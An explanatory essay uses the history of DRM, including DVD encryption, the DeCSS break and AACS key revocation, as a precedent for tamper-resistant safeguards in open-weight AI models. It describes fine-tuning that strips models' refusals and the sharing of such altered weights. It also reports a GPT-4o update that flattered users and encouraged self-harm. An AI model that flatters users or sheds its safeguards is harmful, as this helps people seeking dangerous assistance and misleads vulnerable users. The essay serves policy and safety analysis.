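# Digital Rights Management and Software Copy Protection as a Precedent for Tamper-Resistant AI Models

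## What copy protection is and why it is compared with safeguards in AI models

Copy protection is any technical measure that keeps people from copying or using software, films, music or games without permission. Digital rights management (DRM), its best-known branch, restricts what a buyer can do with a digital work, usually by encrypting the work and controlling who gets the key. The security engineer Ross Anderson describes the usual arrangement in the textbook chapter *Copyright and DRM* (2020). The publisher encrypts a file, which is useless without its key. Each customer receives a licence containing that key (locked under another key unique to the customer) and a statement of what the customer may do. The player program unlocks the file, and the scheme depends on that program obeying the statement.

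Most of the techniques go back to software for personal computers. Early computers belonged to large organisations, and manufacturers gave them programs free. Cheap microcomputers created a mass market for software in the late 1970s, and copying came with it. In 1976 Bill Gates complained in an open letter that fewer than 10% of microcomputer users had paid Microsoft for its BASIC programming language. Software on bigger machines could check the processor's serial number, but early microcomputers didn't have one, so publishers had to find something else unique to check for. Some sold a dongle, a small device that plugged into the computer and answered the program's queries. Others hid an essential piece of code in a disk sector that they had marked as faulty, which ordinary copying tools skipped. In 1989 Anderson worked on a product that recorded a PC's extension cards, memory and printer,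 and told the user to phone a helpline if these changed too much.

Hobbyists beat most of these protections with one method. They ran the program under a debugger, a tool for stepping through code one instruction at a time, found the calls to the protection routine and deleted them. The resulting program, without its protection, is called a crack. A bypass leaves the protection in place and sends it false responses, for example by imitating the dongle. Many people cracked programs for sport and raced to put the results online. Paying customers often used the cracked copies too, because they were easier to back up and tended to be more reliable.

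Vendors of mass-market programs mostly stopped using copy protection, partly because it annoyed buyers and partly because some sharing brought in new ones. The method that lasted was keeping some critical code where the customer could not copy it, such as in a dongle, on a licence server or, since the early 2010s, in the cloud. Anderson writes that when the vendor runs the program on its own machines and sells subscriptions, "the issue of copy protection goes away".

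### Models that anyone can download

An AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, consists mainly of its weights, which are numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, much as the software industry now does. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) prefer that term to "open-source" in *Beyond the Binary* because many such releases leave out the training data and the full code.

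Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data, and it costs far less than the original training. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its own contracts. Fine-tuning can also teach a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, which would undo one of its safeguards. Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from helping with dangerous tasks. Developers commonly train the model to refuse such requests and add filters that screen questions and answers. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

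A company that runs a model on its own servers can support the model's safeguards by checking who its customers are, watching for misuse, closing accounts and repairing mistakes. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases to show how much of this support is lost when users can download the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it served from its own machines. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users were downloading more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could stop distributing the file, but every existing copy would keep working, and nobody could see what its owner did with it.

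Filters don't help here either, because they run alongside the weights and the user can leave them out. Licence terms offer little more protection. Özcan and colleagues mention the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

A developer could avoid all this by never releasing weights, but would give up a lot. Casper and colleagues point to the independent safety research that became possible when DeepSeek released its R1 model. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes open weights as the only way an AI can truly belong to its user, but notes that they also remove any gatekeeper who might stop a criminal. Tamper resistance is the effort it takes to remove a protection from a product that the attacker fully possesses. It seems to offer a way out of this tradeoff, because if removing the safeguards took enough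 effort, a developer could release a model for every good use and still prevent the bad ones.

Nuclear planners once had a similar hope for a physical material. In March 1946 the Acheson–Lilienthal report, a US plan for international control of atomic energy, proposed that "denatured" uranium and plutonium could be shared fairly safely for peaceful work because they would be difficult to turn back into bomb material. Within weeks, a panel of Manhattan Project scientists cautioned that denaturing could not by itself remove the danger. The panel included Robert Oppenheimer, who had helped write the report.

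### Who has drawn the comparison with DRM

Most people who have explicitly compared AI controls with DRM were writing about related problems. The security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024), for example, was writing about chips. Two American think tanks, RAND and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), had proposed AI chips that would do certain work only under a cryptographically signed licence, as a way to enforce export controls on China. Rohlf called the idea "conceptually very similar" to DRM in design, enforcement and implementation. He argued that it could still be worthwhile, but only if each chip had to be defeated separately and at high cost, since a single software flaw shared by all the chips would make the attack cheap.

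CNAS (2024) had cited related precedents as grounds for optimism. Mechanisms on the iPhone's chips keep unauthorised applications off the phone, and many multiplayer games use a security chip in the player's PC to prevent cheating, so much of the technology already exists and works at scale. Rohlf granted that the iPhone's secure chip had largely held up in recent years, but replied that a state that wants to train AI models will spend far more on breaking such protections than anyone has spent on unlocking a phone.

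Alec Muffett is more flatly sceptical in *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*, a response to a report on how companies should protect their weights from theft. He lists three attempts at control that he watched fail: over the source code of the Unix operating system, over cryptography, and over copied music and films. He prefers the parallel with Unix, which the freely available Linux eventually displaced, and it leads him to recommend openness as a competitive strategy. His argument is about whether secrecy lasts, so it is less relevant to a safeguard inside a model whose developer has already chosen to give the weights away. In a separate post, *Digital Rights Management (DRM) doesn’t work*, he objects to a draft Californian law on labelling the origin of images, which he sees as the return of an idea that engineers had learned to distrust.

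Safeguards built into a model's weights are usually compared with things other than DRM. An essay on biological risk, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, compares the task to designing a clock so that someone who owns both the clock and a toolkit cannot make it show a certain hour. DRM fits that description very well, but this is an inference from the structure of the two problems, and it needs an argument.

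### The attacker owns the lock

Ordinary cryptography protects a message between two people who trust each other from a third who lacks the key, but in copy protection the recipient and the attacker are the same person. To show a film, the viewer's player must hold both the encrypted film and the means of decrypting it. The publisher can scramble the key or scatter it through the player's software, but cannot leave it out, because then paying customers could not watch the film.

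A downloaded model is in the same position as copy-protected software. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) assumes that adversaries have full access to the weights. They need that access to run the model, and anyone who controls a machine can inspect and change whatever runs on it.

Possession also gives the attacker time and privacy. A thief guessing passwords on a bank's login page gets a few tries before the bank locks the account, and each try leaves a record. Someone with a game disc or a model's weights can fail thousands of times without anyone knowing. If an attempt ruins their copy, they can start again from the original file. The defender must finish the design before release and cannot see which attacks are close to succeeding.

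Models are easier to protect than films in one respect. A film's publisher must deliver what it wants to protect, but a general-use model does not need to contain detailed knowledge of, say, how to grow a pathogen. A developer can remove such material from the training data, leaving less for an attacker to recover. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that this can resist hostile fine-tuning over ten times better than defences added after training. Even so, Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, and that in practice defenders can only hope to make the work burdensome.

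### The darknet argument

The standard statement of why one break matters so much comes from inside the software industry. Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002), were four Microsoft engineers, Peter Biddle, Paul England, Marcus Peinado and Bryan Willman. By "darknet" they meant all the ways in which people share copied works, from discs passed between friends to file-sharing networks. They reasoned from three assumptions:

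1. Some fraction of users will be able to get any widely distributed work in a form that permits copying.
2. Users will copy works if it is possible and interesting to do so.
3. Fast connections link users to one another.

Given the first assumption, a protection system can fail even if most users cannot break it. Once a few experts extract the work, everyone else needs only a copy. Improving the system so that it stops 99.9% of users achieves little if the remaining 0.1% are willing to share what they extract.

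Biddle and colleagues also called a system weak against "break once, break everywhere" attacks if what an attacker learns from one copy opens all the others, and strong if each copy has to be attacked separately. Their example of a weak system was DVD encryption. Tools for defeating it spread around the world although American law made it a crime to develop them. This kind of attack became better known as "break once, run everywhere" (BORE). Dr. Dobb's, a programmers' magazine, used that phrase for the case where even an uncopiable disc fails because its contents end up on a website. Biddle used the abbreviation in 2002, in a mailing-list exchange quoted by the pseudonymous critic Nomen Nescio (2002). He defended Microsoft's planned security architecture for PCs on the ground that "compromised secrets shouldn't result in a BORE attack".

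Biddle and colleagues' 2002 paper argues that the effectiveness of DRM depends on how fast copies spread. Even sophisticated DRM is ineffective if the darknet delivers any work instantly to whoever wants it. But when people share only within small, isolated groups, weak DRM can be enough, because a copy unlocked in one group doesn't reach the others. Real cases fall between these extremes. In 2002, songs spread freely, while films were still too large for most people's connections. Corporate buyers mattered less to the darknet because they mostly try to stay legal. The paper did not cover military and industrial secrets, since few people hold them.

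The paper advised publishers to compete on convenience and low cost rather than add security. A song locked with DRM is less useful than the same song from the darknet, so extra security can drive buyers away. Anderson's account of the following two decades mostly supports this advice, as streaming services replaced locked files.

The blog Freedom to Tinker (2002) described the paper as well argued but not at all new, since independent security experts had held the same view for years. According to the blog, the most severe consequence of this view is that copy prevention has to be perfect where file sharing is widespread. Biddle and colleagues put less weight on perfection, which was right for their purposes. A publisher loses money in proportion to the number of people who use the illicit copy, so slowing its spread is worth paying for.

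Open-weight models satisfy the three assumptions at least as well as songs did. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Anyone who removes a model's safeguards can publish the altered weights, so later users don't need to know how to fine-tune. People can share these models openly on Hugging Face, the main public repository, which hosts more than 200,000 text-generation models by Özcan and colleagues' count. Every copy of a released model is identical, so a method that removes the safeguards from one copy works on all of them.

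### Can a program hide from the person running it?

The darknet argument's first assumption is based on experience, so one could still hope for a mathematical way around it. This would be a method of scrambling a program so that its owner can run it but learn nothing else from it, which cryptographers call obfuscation. In the ideal version, someone with the scrambled code would learn no more than someone who could only enter inputs and read the outputs.

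In 2001 Boaz Barak and six co-authors proved that no method can scramble every program so that its code reveals nothing more than running it would. Their proof uses a program that contains a secret password and a secret reply. Given the password, it prints the reply. Given the code of any program, it runs that program on the password and prints 1 if the result is the reply, and 0 otherwise. Someone who can only run the program will almost never guess the password, so they can't distinguish it from one that always prints 0. Someone who has the code, however scrambled, can feed that code to the program itself and see it print 1. Barak and his co-authors also constructed programs whose entire original code anyone can reconstruct from any working version.

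These are contrived programs, and the theorem leaves open that a particular useful program, perhaps even a language model, could be hidden well. It rules out a tool guaranteed to work on any product a publisher applies it to. The same paper proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs have the same size and give the same output on every input, nobody with realistic computing power should be able to tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. A scrambler that meets this goal hides a program about as well as any scrambler could. For years cryptographers had only candidate constructions whose security was doubtful. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai gave one based on assumptions that cryptographers have studied and broadly trust.

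The construction requires too much computation to be practical for now. Its running time grows only polynomially, which theorists count as efficient, but it stacks several computationally heavy layers of cryptography, and nobody has publicly shown it protecting a program of everyday size. A large model already performs billions of arithmetic operations for each word it produces, so multiplying that work even by a modest factor would be a burden.

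Even if obfuscation became practical, it would not prevent copying, because a scrambled program runs for anyone who has it. It might protect AI safeguards better than it protects films, since a model that users could run but not read would be hard to fine-tune. But users could still query the model privately and without limit, with no company monitoring for prompts that get past its refusals.

### How long until the first break

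If a lock will give way eventually, its value lies in the time to first break, the period from release to the first public defeat. A toy calculation shows what that period depends on. Let *n* people attack a protection, and let each succeed in any given month with probability *p*. The chance that all of them fail for *t* months is

(1 − *p*)^(*nt*)

Setting this equal to one half gives the median time to the first break:

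*t* = ln 2 / (−*n* ln(1 − *p*)) ≈ 0.69 / (*np*)

If each attacker has a 1% chance (*p*) of breaking the protection each month, the chance that it has been broken reaches 50% after about 69 attacker-months. Fifty attackers reach that total in about 1.4 months, and five take about 14. The protection has a 55% chance of lasting a full year against five attackers but only about a 0.25% chance against fifty, even if all the attackers are equally skilled. Making the protection ten times harder to break adds about as much delay as reducing the number of attackers by 90%, so an obscure product with mediocre protection may outlast a famous one with excellent protection.

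The numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured *p*, and the formula wrongly assumes that attackers work independently and with steady effort. Attackers share partial results, so one person's failure can help another succeed later. Their effort is greatest when a release is new and falls when something newer appears. Some also succeed without telling anyone, which makes the protection look stronger in the public record than it is.

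The most misleading assumption may be that *p*, each attacker's monthly chance of breaking the lock, is known. Suppose instead that a new lock is equally likely to be a good one, with *p* at 0.1%, or a bad one, with *p* at 1.9%. The average is still 1%. Against fifty attackers, the median survival time rises only from 1.4 months to about 2.3, but the chance of surviving a year rises from 0.25% to 27%, nearly all of it from the good locks. Surviving a year against serious attackers is therefore evidence that a protection is strong, and the average for its class is a poor guide to its strength.

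With model weights, *p* probably rises over time. The essay that uses the clock comparison argues that the skill needed to fine-tune a model is a fragile barrier when AI companies are building systems to automate that work, and it treats safeguards as a way of gaining time for other defences. A film studio can change the keys on its next disc and a game publisher can update the lock in its next title, but weights that people have already downloaded stay the same. Attackers can keep working on them for as long as they like.

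## DVD encryption and the law that backed it

DVD encryption, Biddle and colleagues' example of a weak lock, has an unusually full public record because courts in the United States and Norway both heard evidence about it. The American court described the system's origins in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes* (United States District Court, S.D. New York, 2000). Film studios had been selling films on videotape, which loses quality with each copy. DVDs store films digitally, so a copy of a copy is as good as the original, and the studios hesitated to release films on them. The electronics companies needed films to sell their players. In 1996 Matsushita and Toshiba offered the studios a lock called the Content Scramble System (CSS). The studios adopted it and began selling DVDs in early 1997.

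### Player keys, disc keys and title keys

CSS scrambles the film with a title key. The disc carries that title key in locked form, and the key that unlocks it is the disc key. The disc key is on the disc too, in many copies, each locked under a different player key. Frank Stevenson (1999), in *Cryptanalysis of Contents Scrambling System*, counted 409 copies. The player keys themselves are not on the disc. Each manufacturer received one or a few of them and built them into its players. When someone inserts a disc, the player works through the layers:

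1. It uses its player key to unlock one copy of the disc key.
2. It tests the result against a check value on the disc, and tries another of its player keys if the test fails.
3. It uses the disc key to unlock the title key.
4. It uses the title key to unscramble the film during playback.

On a computer, the DVD drive and the player program must also identify themselves to each other, and the drive withholds the keys from a program that fails to do so.

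This arrangement let a single disc play on every brand of machine, even though different brands held different keys. It also meant that every player had to contain a key its owner was not supposed to learn. The licence required manufacturers to hide their keys, made them liable for large damages if they didn't, and barred them from building digital outputs that could feed a copying device. Any company could get a licence for a fee of one million yen (about $9,200) per type of product. Hundreds did, so the security of all DVDs depended on the most careless of them.

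Some of those companies made software players for PCs. The Oslo first instance court's *Jon Johansen Court Decision* (2003) quotes a report by two experts, who thought a tamperproof chip could keep a player key from the player's owner but a program on a PC could hardly do so.

### The break of 1999

In 1999 nobody sold a DVD player for Linux. Linux programmers publish their source code, but the DVD licence required secrecy. On 11 September, Jon Lech Johansen, a 15-year-old Norwegian, discussed in an online chat how to find a software player that protected its decryption keys poorly. Eleven days later he learned that a German programmer known only as "the nomad" had the decryption method. The nomad had worked it out by reverse-engineering Xing, a PC player that left its keys more or less unprotected.

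Johansen combined the nomad's code with code by another programmer, Derek Fawcus, that handled the exchange with the drive. He added a simple interface so that "the average joe" could use the program, and posted it online as DeCSS on 6 October 1999. DeCSS saved an unscrambled copy of a film to the computer's hard disk.

Johansen tried to keep the source code private because it contained the Xing key, and he feared that the licensing body, the DVD Copy Control Association, would withdraw that key and disable his program. He uploaded the source by mistake on the first day and quickly took it down, but Brian Demsky had already downloaded it. The next day Demsky told Johansen that he had a program to find the other player keys by guessing, at 2.5 million guesses a second on a 450 MHz computer. On 9 October, three days after DeCSS appeared, Demsky sent Johansen about 400 keys.

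Guessing worked because the keys were short. A CSS key is 40 bits long, so there are 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible keys. At Demsky's rate, one computer could try them all in about five days. In *DVD Encryption Broken*, Schneier (1999) said he did not know why anyone had chosen 40 bits, since the security agencies had no reason to care about films. Stevenson attributed the choice to American export rules, which restricted stronger encryption.

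Stevenson then found that the cipher wasted most of those 40 bits. He reported his first result in late October, as he recounts in *More on CSS* (1999), and published a fuller analysis on 8 November. CSS generates its scrambling sequence by adding together the outputs of two simple number generators, and the smaller one has only 2¹⁶ (65,536) possible starting states. Someone who knows six bytes of the sequence can try each of those states, subtract the output it produces, and check whether the other generator could have produced the remainder. This cuts the search from 1.1 trillion possibilities to 65,536, a factor of about 17 million.

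His other main attack recovered a disc key from the check value that every disc carries, without using a player key. It took about 2²⁵ (34 million) steps and finished in under 18 seconds on a 450 MHz Pentium III. The judges in Johansen's later appeal, Skjæggestad, Stavang and colleagues (2003), concluded in *The Norwegian DVD case* that CSS had given as much protection as a 16-bit key.

Longer keys and a better cipher would have stopped Demsky and Stevenson, but not the nomad, who found the key in the player. They also would not have stopped a Russian called "Landy". According to chat logs in the Norwegian case, Landy captured film data in April 1999 from a running copy of the PowerDVD player after the program had unscrambled it.

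CSS was on the market for more than two and a half years before DeCSS appeared, a long time for such a poor design to go unbroken. Skjæggestad and colleagues attribute the failure to the weakness of the protection, not to unusually intense attacks. CSS probably lasted that long because few capable people had tried to break it.

### Why the studios could not repair it

In theory, CSS could handle leaked keys. Each disc held a separate copy of its disc key for each player key, so the studios could revoke a leaked player key by leaving its copy off future discs. Players that relied on the leaked key could not open those discs. Quick revocation might have stopped the first version of DeCSS from opening new discs, but it would also have cut off Xing's paying customers until they got a new key.

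Demsky's list made revoking player keys useless, because the studios could not revoke some 400 keys without producing discs that no existing player could read. Stevenson's attack on the check value made player keys unnecessary anyway. Revocation also could not protect films already on sale, because those discs carried all their locked keys.

The remaining option was to replace CSS entirely, but a new system risked making existing players obsolete. By the time of the American trial in 2000, the studios had released over 4,000 films on DVD in the United States, and more than five million households there owned players. The New York court compared releasing DeCSS to printing a bank vault's combination in a national newspaper, and added that a bank could change its combination far more easily than the studios could change CSS. The designers of the encryption system for Blu-ray, the DVD's successor,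 used longer keys and planned for replacing them.

### Making circumvention illegal

Governments began to give such locks legal backing around the time the first DVDs went on sale. In December 1996 a World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) conference in Geneva adopted the WIPO Copyright Treaty. Article 11 requires the treaty's members to provide "adequate legal protection and effective legal remedies" against people who circumvent the technical measures that authors use to protect their rights. The United States followed in October 1998 with the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA).

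Section 1201 of the DMCA is an anti-circumvention law, meaning that it forbids breaking a protection measure separately from any copying that follows. It prohibits the act of circumventing a measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, which a congressional committee compared to breaking into a locked room to get a copy of a book. It also prohibits offering the public any technology that meets one of these tests:

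- its main purpose is circumvention;
- it has little other commercial use;
- its supplier markets it for circumvention.

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act has exceptions for some reverse engineering, encryption research and security testing. Because the section protects copyrighted works, it is uncertain whether it would cover a lock on model weights.

In January 2000 eight studios used the ban on tools to sue Eric Corley and two others who later settled. Corley published the hacker magazine *2600*, which had been offering DeCSS on its website. The court ordered him to take the program down. He did, but he kept links to other sites that offered it and urged readers to put up more copies. By July he had nearly 500 links.

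In August 2000 Judge Lewis Kaplan ruled against Corley on every main point. Corley's lawyers had argued that a 40-bit cipher was too weak to "effectively" control access, as the statute requires. Kaplan replied that, under the statute's definition, a measure qualifies if a user normally needs the owner's authority to get through it. Corley's reading would have limited the law to locks that nobody could break, which don't need legal protection. His lawyers also argued that programmers had written DeCSS to play films on Linux. Kaplan doubted this and held that it made no difference, because the statute bans supplying the tool regardless of motive.

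Corley's constitutional defence was that computer code is speech. Kaplan accepted that code expresses ideas but held that the government may regulate what code makes a machine do. He was more cautious about links, because people might stop linking to anything risky if they could be liable for whatever was on a linked site. He therefore limited liability to people who know the linked site offers an unlawful tool and link to it in order to spread the tool. He expected the ban on links to matter mainly for foreign sites, which American courts could not easily reach.

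The defence also argued that an order would be pointless because DeCSS was already all over the internet. Kaplan admitted that this had troubled him, but answered that a court may stop a defendant from burning a pasture even when a wildfire is approaching it. An appeals court upheld the decision in 2001, as The IT Law Wiki records.

### The same program in a Norwegian court

Norway's economic crime unit prosecuted Johansen after complaints from the film industry. It charged him under a section of the criminal code that punishes breaking a protection to gain unauthorised access to data, and it asked for a 90-day suspended sentence. The Oslo court acquitted him in January 2003. Johansen said he had tried DeCSS on *The Matrix* and *The Fifth Element*, which he had bought in shops, and the prosecution could not prove he had used it on pirated films. The court reasoned that people who are entitled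 to watch a film do not gain unauthorised access by watching it in a way the producer did not intend. It also refused to convict him of helping others to break the law, because the program had lawful uses and nobody had shown that he wrote it for piracy.

The appeal judges agreed unanimously that December. They added that a buyer may make a private copy because DVDs scratch easily, and that the small print on a cover could not take that right away. Prosecutors dropped the case on 5 January 2004, according to EDRi's *Norway* (2004).

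The courts disagreed partly about Johansen's motives, since the Norwegian appeal judges believed that he wanted to help build a Linux player and Kaplan did not. The legal tests differed more, because the Norwegian provision depended on whether a person had a right to the data, while section 1201 depended on what the tool was for. Distributing the program could therefore be unlawful in New York even though Norway had no grounds to punish Johansen.

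### What the law achieved

The law did not make decryption code unavailable. Programmers around the world wrote hundreds of programs equivalent to DeCSS. Protesters put the method on T-shirts and into a haiku, and open-source video players came to rely on a free decryption library. The DVD Copy Control Association's trade-secret lawsuit in California failed because CSS was no longer secret.

The law was more effective at keeping copying features out of ordinary products, because manufacturers, unlike anonymous programmers, have licences and assets to lose. After the Reimerdes ruling, a company that wanted to sell DVD players in the United States had no obvious lawful way around the licence and its ban on copyable outputs. By the time of the trial, two companies had accepted the studios' terms and planned to sell licensed players for Linux.

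Even licensed companies did not obey every term. Discs carried region codes, which many buyers hated, so that a film bought in the United States would not play on a European machine. Skjæggestad and colleagues noted that authorised players that ignored the codes were on sale despite the licence. The effect of the statute is also hard to separate from that of the licence. The licence already bound the companies that signed it, so the statute's added effect was to deter others from building players or copying software without signing.

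### The defence that the lock was for ordinary buyers

Defenders of copy protection commonly reply that it only needs to keep ordinary buyers from copying, not stop experts. CSS could hardly have served any other purpose, since commercial pirates with special equipment could copy a disc with its encryption intact. The Norwegian judges described factories in Southeast Asia that made legal DVDs by day and illegal ones by night. By the defenders' standard, CSS failed seriously when DeCSS let people who knew nothing about programming copy DVDs.

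The studios took DeCSS more seriously in court than in public. When Corley's lawyers quoted industry statements that it was no cause for concern, Judge Kaplan dismissed the statements as attempts to "spin" public opinion.

Other obstacles also kept ordinary buyers from copying films, so the lock's own effect is hard to measure. In 1999 a DVD burner cost about 20,000 Norwegian kroner (roughly $2,500), blank discs were too small for a whole film, and sending one uncompressed over an ISDN line took about 12 days. By mid-2000 a free program could compress a film to fit on a one-dollar CD, but the studios' expert still spent 10 to 20 hours matching the sound to the picture. The studios conceded that they had no direct evidence that any particular person had decrypted a film with DeCSS and then sent it over the internet. Their expert did trade a copy of *Sleepless in Seattle* for one of *The Matrix*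 with someone he found in a chat room, an exchange that took about six hours.

Stopping most buyers from copying is enough to protect revenue. It would be much less useful to an AI developer worried about a few people who want help with a weapon, because they are the most likely to look for a tool that breaks the protection.

DVDs' share of film income rose between 2000 and 2003, while free tools for removing the encryption were available. Testimony in the 2000 trial put DVDs at about 35% of Warner Brothers' home-video revenue and home video at about 40% of its income from films, so DVDs brought in roughly 14% of its film income. In the Norwegian appeal three years later, the corresponding shares were 80% and 60%, or roughly 48%. Because the studios encrypted nearly all their DVDs, there is no comparable set of unencrypted discs to show whether they would have earned less without CSS.

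## Blu-ray discs and streaming video: locks whose keys can be replaced

After CSS failed, Intel, IBM, Microsoft, Panasonic, Sony, Toshiba, Disney and Warner Bros. formed a licensing body, AACS LA. In April 2005 it published the first version of the next lock for film discs, the Advanced Access Content System (AACS). Two rival high-definition formats, Blu-ray and HD DVD, used AACS, but HD DVD's backers abandoned their format in 2008.

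CSS had a secret cipher and 40-bit keys. AACS uses 128-bit keys and the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a public cipher that cryptographers had already studied for years. At the speed at which Brian Demsky guessed DVD keys in 1999, trying every AACS key would take about 4 × 10²⁴ years. Attackers would have to extract keys from players, as the nomad had done with Xing, and the designers planned for that. *Advanced Access Content System (AACS)* (AACS LA, 2012), a later edition of the specification, lists revoking the keys of individual compromised devices among its design goals.

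When someone inserts a disc, the player goes through these steps:

1. It uses its own secret device keys to work out a processing key.
2. It uses the processing key to unlock a media key, which the disc carries in a file called the media key block.
3. It combines the media key with an identifying number that the factory put on the disc in a form home recorders cannot reproduce. The result is a key for that film's discs.
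4. It uses that key to unlock the title keys, which unscramble the film.

AACS LA can revoke players at the second step by issuing a new media key block that only the remaining players can use to get the media key. Studios then put the new block on their next discs.

### How to shut out one player among eight

The specification has room for 2³¹ (about 2.1 billion) players, each with a position at the bottom of a branching tree. A tree for eight players is enough to show the method:

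```
              A
        B           C
     D     E     F     G
    1 2   3 4   5 6   7 8
```

Every letter and number in the tree has its own key. A one-way calculation turns any key into the keys below it, but nobody can reverse it to get the keys above. Each player can work out every key except those on the path from its own position to the top. Player 3, for example, stores keys 4, D and C and uses them to derive every other key except 3, E, B and A.

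To revoke player 3, AACS LA locks the media key with key 3. The other seven players can work out key 3 and open the disc, but player 3 cannot. To revoke players 3 and 4 together, AACS LA uses key E, which only the other six players have.

Revoking players 3 and 6 together is harder, because player 6 knows key 3 and player 3 knows key 6. For such cases, each branch also has its own set of keys that only the players within it can calculate. AACS LA locks one copy of the media key with the left branch's key for position 3, which only players 1, 2 and 4 can calculate. It locks another copy with the right branch's key for position 6, which only players 5, 7 and 8 can calculate, so players 3 and 6 can't open either copy.

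This takes far less space than the DVD arrangement. AACS LA reports an average of 1.28 locked copies of the media key per revoked player. At 16 bytes each, the copies needed to revoke a thousand scattered players take up about 20 kilobytes.

Each key in the tree is unknown to at least one player, so when no player has been revoked, no single key works for all of them. A reader's comment on *AACS* (2007), a post on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, described the solution. AACS LA divided the full tree into 512 smaller ones, each with about four million positions, and left one position in each unassigned. In the eight-player tree, this would mean giving nobody position 8 and locking the media key with key 8, which the other seven players could all work out. Millions of players therefore shared a processing key for the early discs, made before any revocations,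 and anyone who found that key could open all of those discs.

### The number that everyone copied

In December 2006 an anonymous programmer using the name muslix64 released BackupHDDVD, a program that decrypted HD DVDs. Software players reduced the picture quality, or refused to play a disc, unless the computer's graphics card and monitor supported another protection scheme called HDCP. Few did at the time, and muslix64 wanted to get around the restriction. The program carried out the published decryption procedure but contained no keys, so users had to find the key for each film themselves.

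WinDVD, a popular software player, left a film's key in the computer's memory after playing it, according to Princeton CITP's blog post *AACS*. By mid-January 2007, websites claimed to have keys for about fifty HD DVDs, roughly a third of those that Amazon sold. On 25 January, AACS LA confirmed the thefts and said that decrypted films were on file-sharing sites. CDRinfo's *AACS Confirms Hacks on high-definition DVD players* (2007) noted that the files were so large, and blank high-definition discs so expensive, that large-scale copying was still impractical.

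On 13 February Arnezami, a member of the Doom9 forum, published a processing key. Schneier on Security's *More AACS Cracking* (2007) explained that this key opened every disc on sale in both formats, whereas Muslix64's method had required a separate key for each film.

AACS LA sent DMCA takedown notices to Google and to websites that displayed the key. Written in hexadecimal, a 128-bit key is only 32 characters long, so people could put it in a headline or a song. Some put it in web addresses, so a notice listing those addresses had to repeat the key. After administrators of Digg, a site where people submitted and voted on news stories, began deleting the key, users flooded the site with it on 1 May, and the administrators gave up. Freedom to Tinker's *Why the 09ers Are So Upset* explained the revolt partly as a reaction to censorship, since internet users often respond to a takedown by copying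 the material.

The letters made the key famous when it was about to lose much of its usefulness, because AACS LA had already announced that it was expiring the affected players' keys.

### Ninety days against five

Revoking a player was harder for software than for hardware. Michael Ayers, an AACS LA spokesman quoted by CDRinfo, explained that each hardware player had its own set of keys, so revoking one left the others working. Copies of a software player shared keys, so revoking WinDVD's keys would have stopped all its customers from playing new discs. AACS LA therefore had the software companies issue free updates with new keys before the new discs reached the shops.

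The updates took months. Princeton CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007) pointed out that if the companies replaced only the keys, attackers could repeat the same analysis and find the new ones. The companies therefore had to reorganise the programs to hide the keys differently, and studios reportedly postponed some films while they waited. DVDBack23 (2007), in *AACS LA talks about cracked keys*, quoted Richard Doherty, a Microsoft executive involved with AACS LA, as saying that the organisation could revoke keys "overnight" but that the licence generally gave manufacturers 90 days to prepare.

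Discs with the new key block went on sale on 22 May, 98 days after Arnezami's post. SlySoft, an Antiguan company that sold copying software, had already broken their protection. *Latest AACS key cracked a week before release*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, reported that a test version of its AnyDVD HD program could open early copies of the *Matrix* trilogy. According to Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007), SlySoft had apparently taken a key from a different player and kept it secret until AACS LA revoked all the known ones. By the end of May somebody had published the new processing key too. HITB's *Latest AACS Processing Key released* (2007) observed that attackers who had once shared their methods openly were becoming more secretive.

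Attackers who kept spare keys secret had an advantage that AACS LA could not remove by revoking faster. Suppose attackers need 21 days to extract a key from an updated player, roughly Princeton CITP's guess, and AACS LA needs 98 days to respond. In each 119-day cycle, a studio could release a protected film only in the first 21 days, about 18% of the time, and even those films would lose their protection when the 21 days ended. An attacker with a spare key could use it as soon as the old one was revoked, which reduces the 21 days to zero.

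AACS LA could identify a secret key by making a test disc that only half of all players could open and running the copying program on it. The result would show which half contained the stolen key, and AACS LA could then split that half in the same way. Searching 2³¹ positions would take only 31 tests, which would be quick with a program like AnyDVD that anyone could run. Readers of Princeton CITP's blog suggested that attackers could instead keep the key on a website and decrypt submitted discs there after a delay of, say, two weeks. Running 31 tests one after another would then take more than a year.

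AACS also had a way to trace copies of films. A studio could record short scenes in several versions with tiny differences, such as a twinkle in a character's eye, and each player could decrypt only one version of each scene. The combination of versions in a pirated copy would help identify the player that produced it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, described AACS in December 2007 at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Germany. The EFF counted well over a dozen kinds of key and four revocation mechanisms, and said that SlySoft was breaking key blocks faster than AACS LA could update them.

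One of those mechanisms was easy to evade. Disc drives held a list of revoked player programs and were supposed to refuse to give those programs the disc's identifying number. In April 2007 attackers modified the built-in software of an HD DVD drive made for the Xbox 360 so that it gave the number to any program. The list worked only if the drive enforced it, whereas modifying a player in the same way would not supply a key it lacked.

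The cycle continued for years, and by August 2022 AACS LA had reached version 78 of the key block, although it had skipped some numbers. Processing keys for discs released in autumn 2008 did not become public until spring 2009. The protection may have improved since 2007, or the people who had the keys may have kept them secret.

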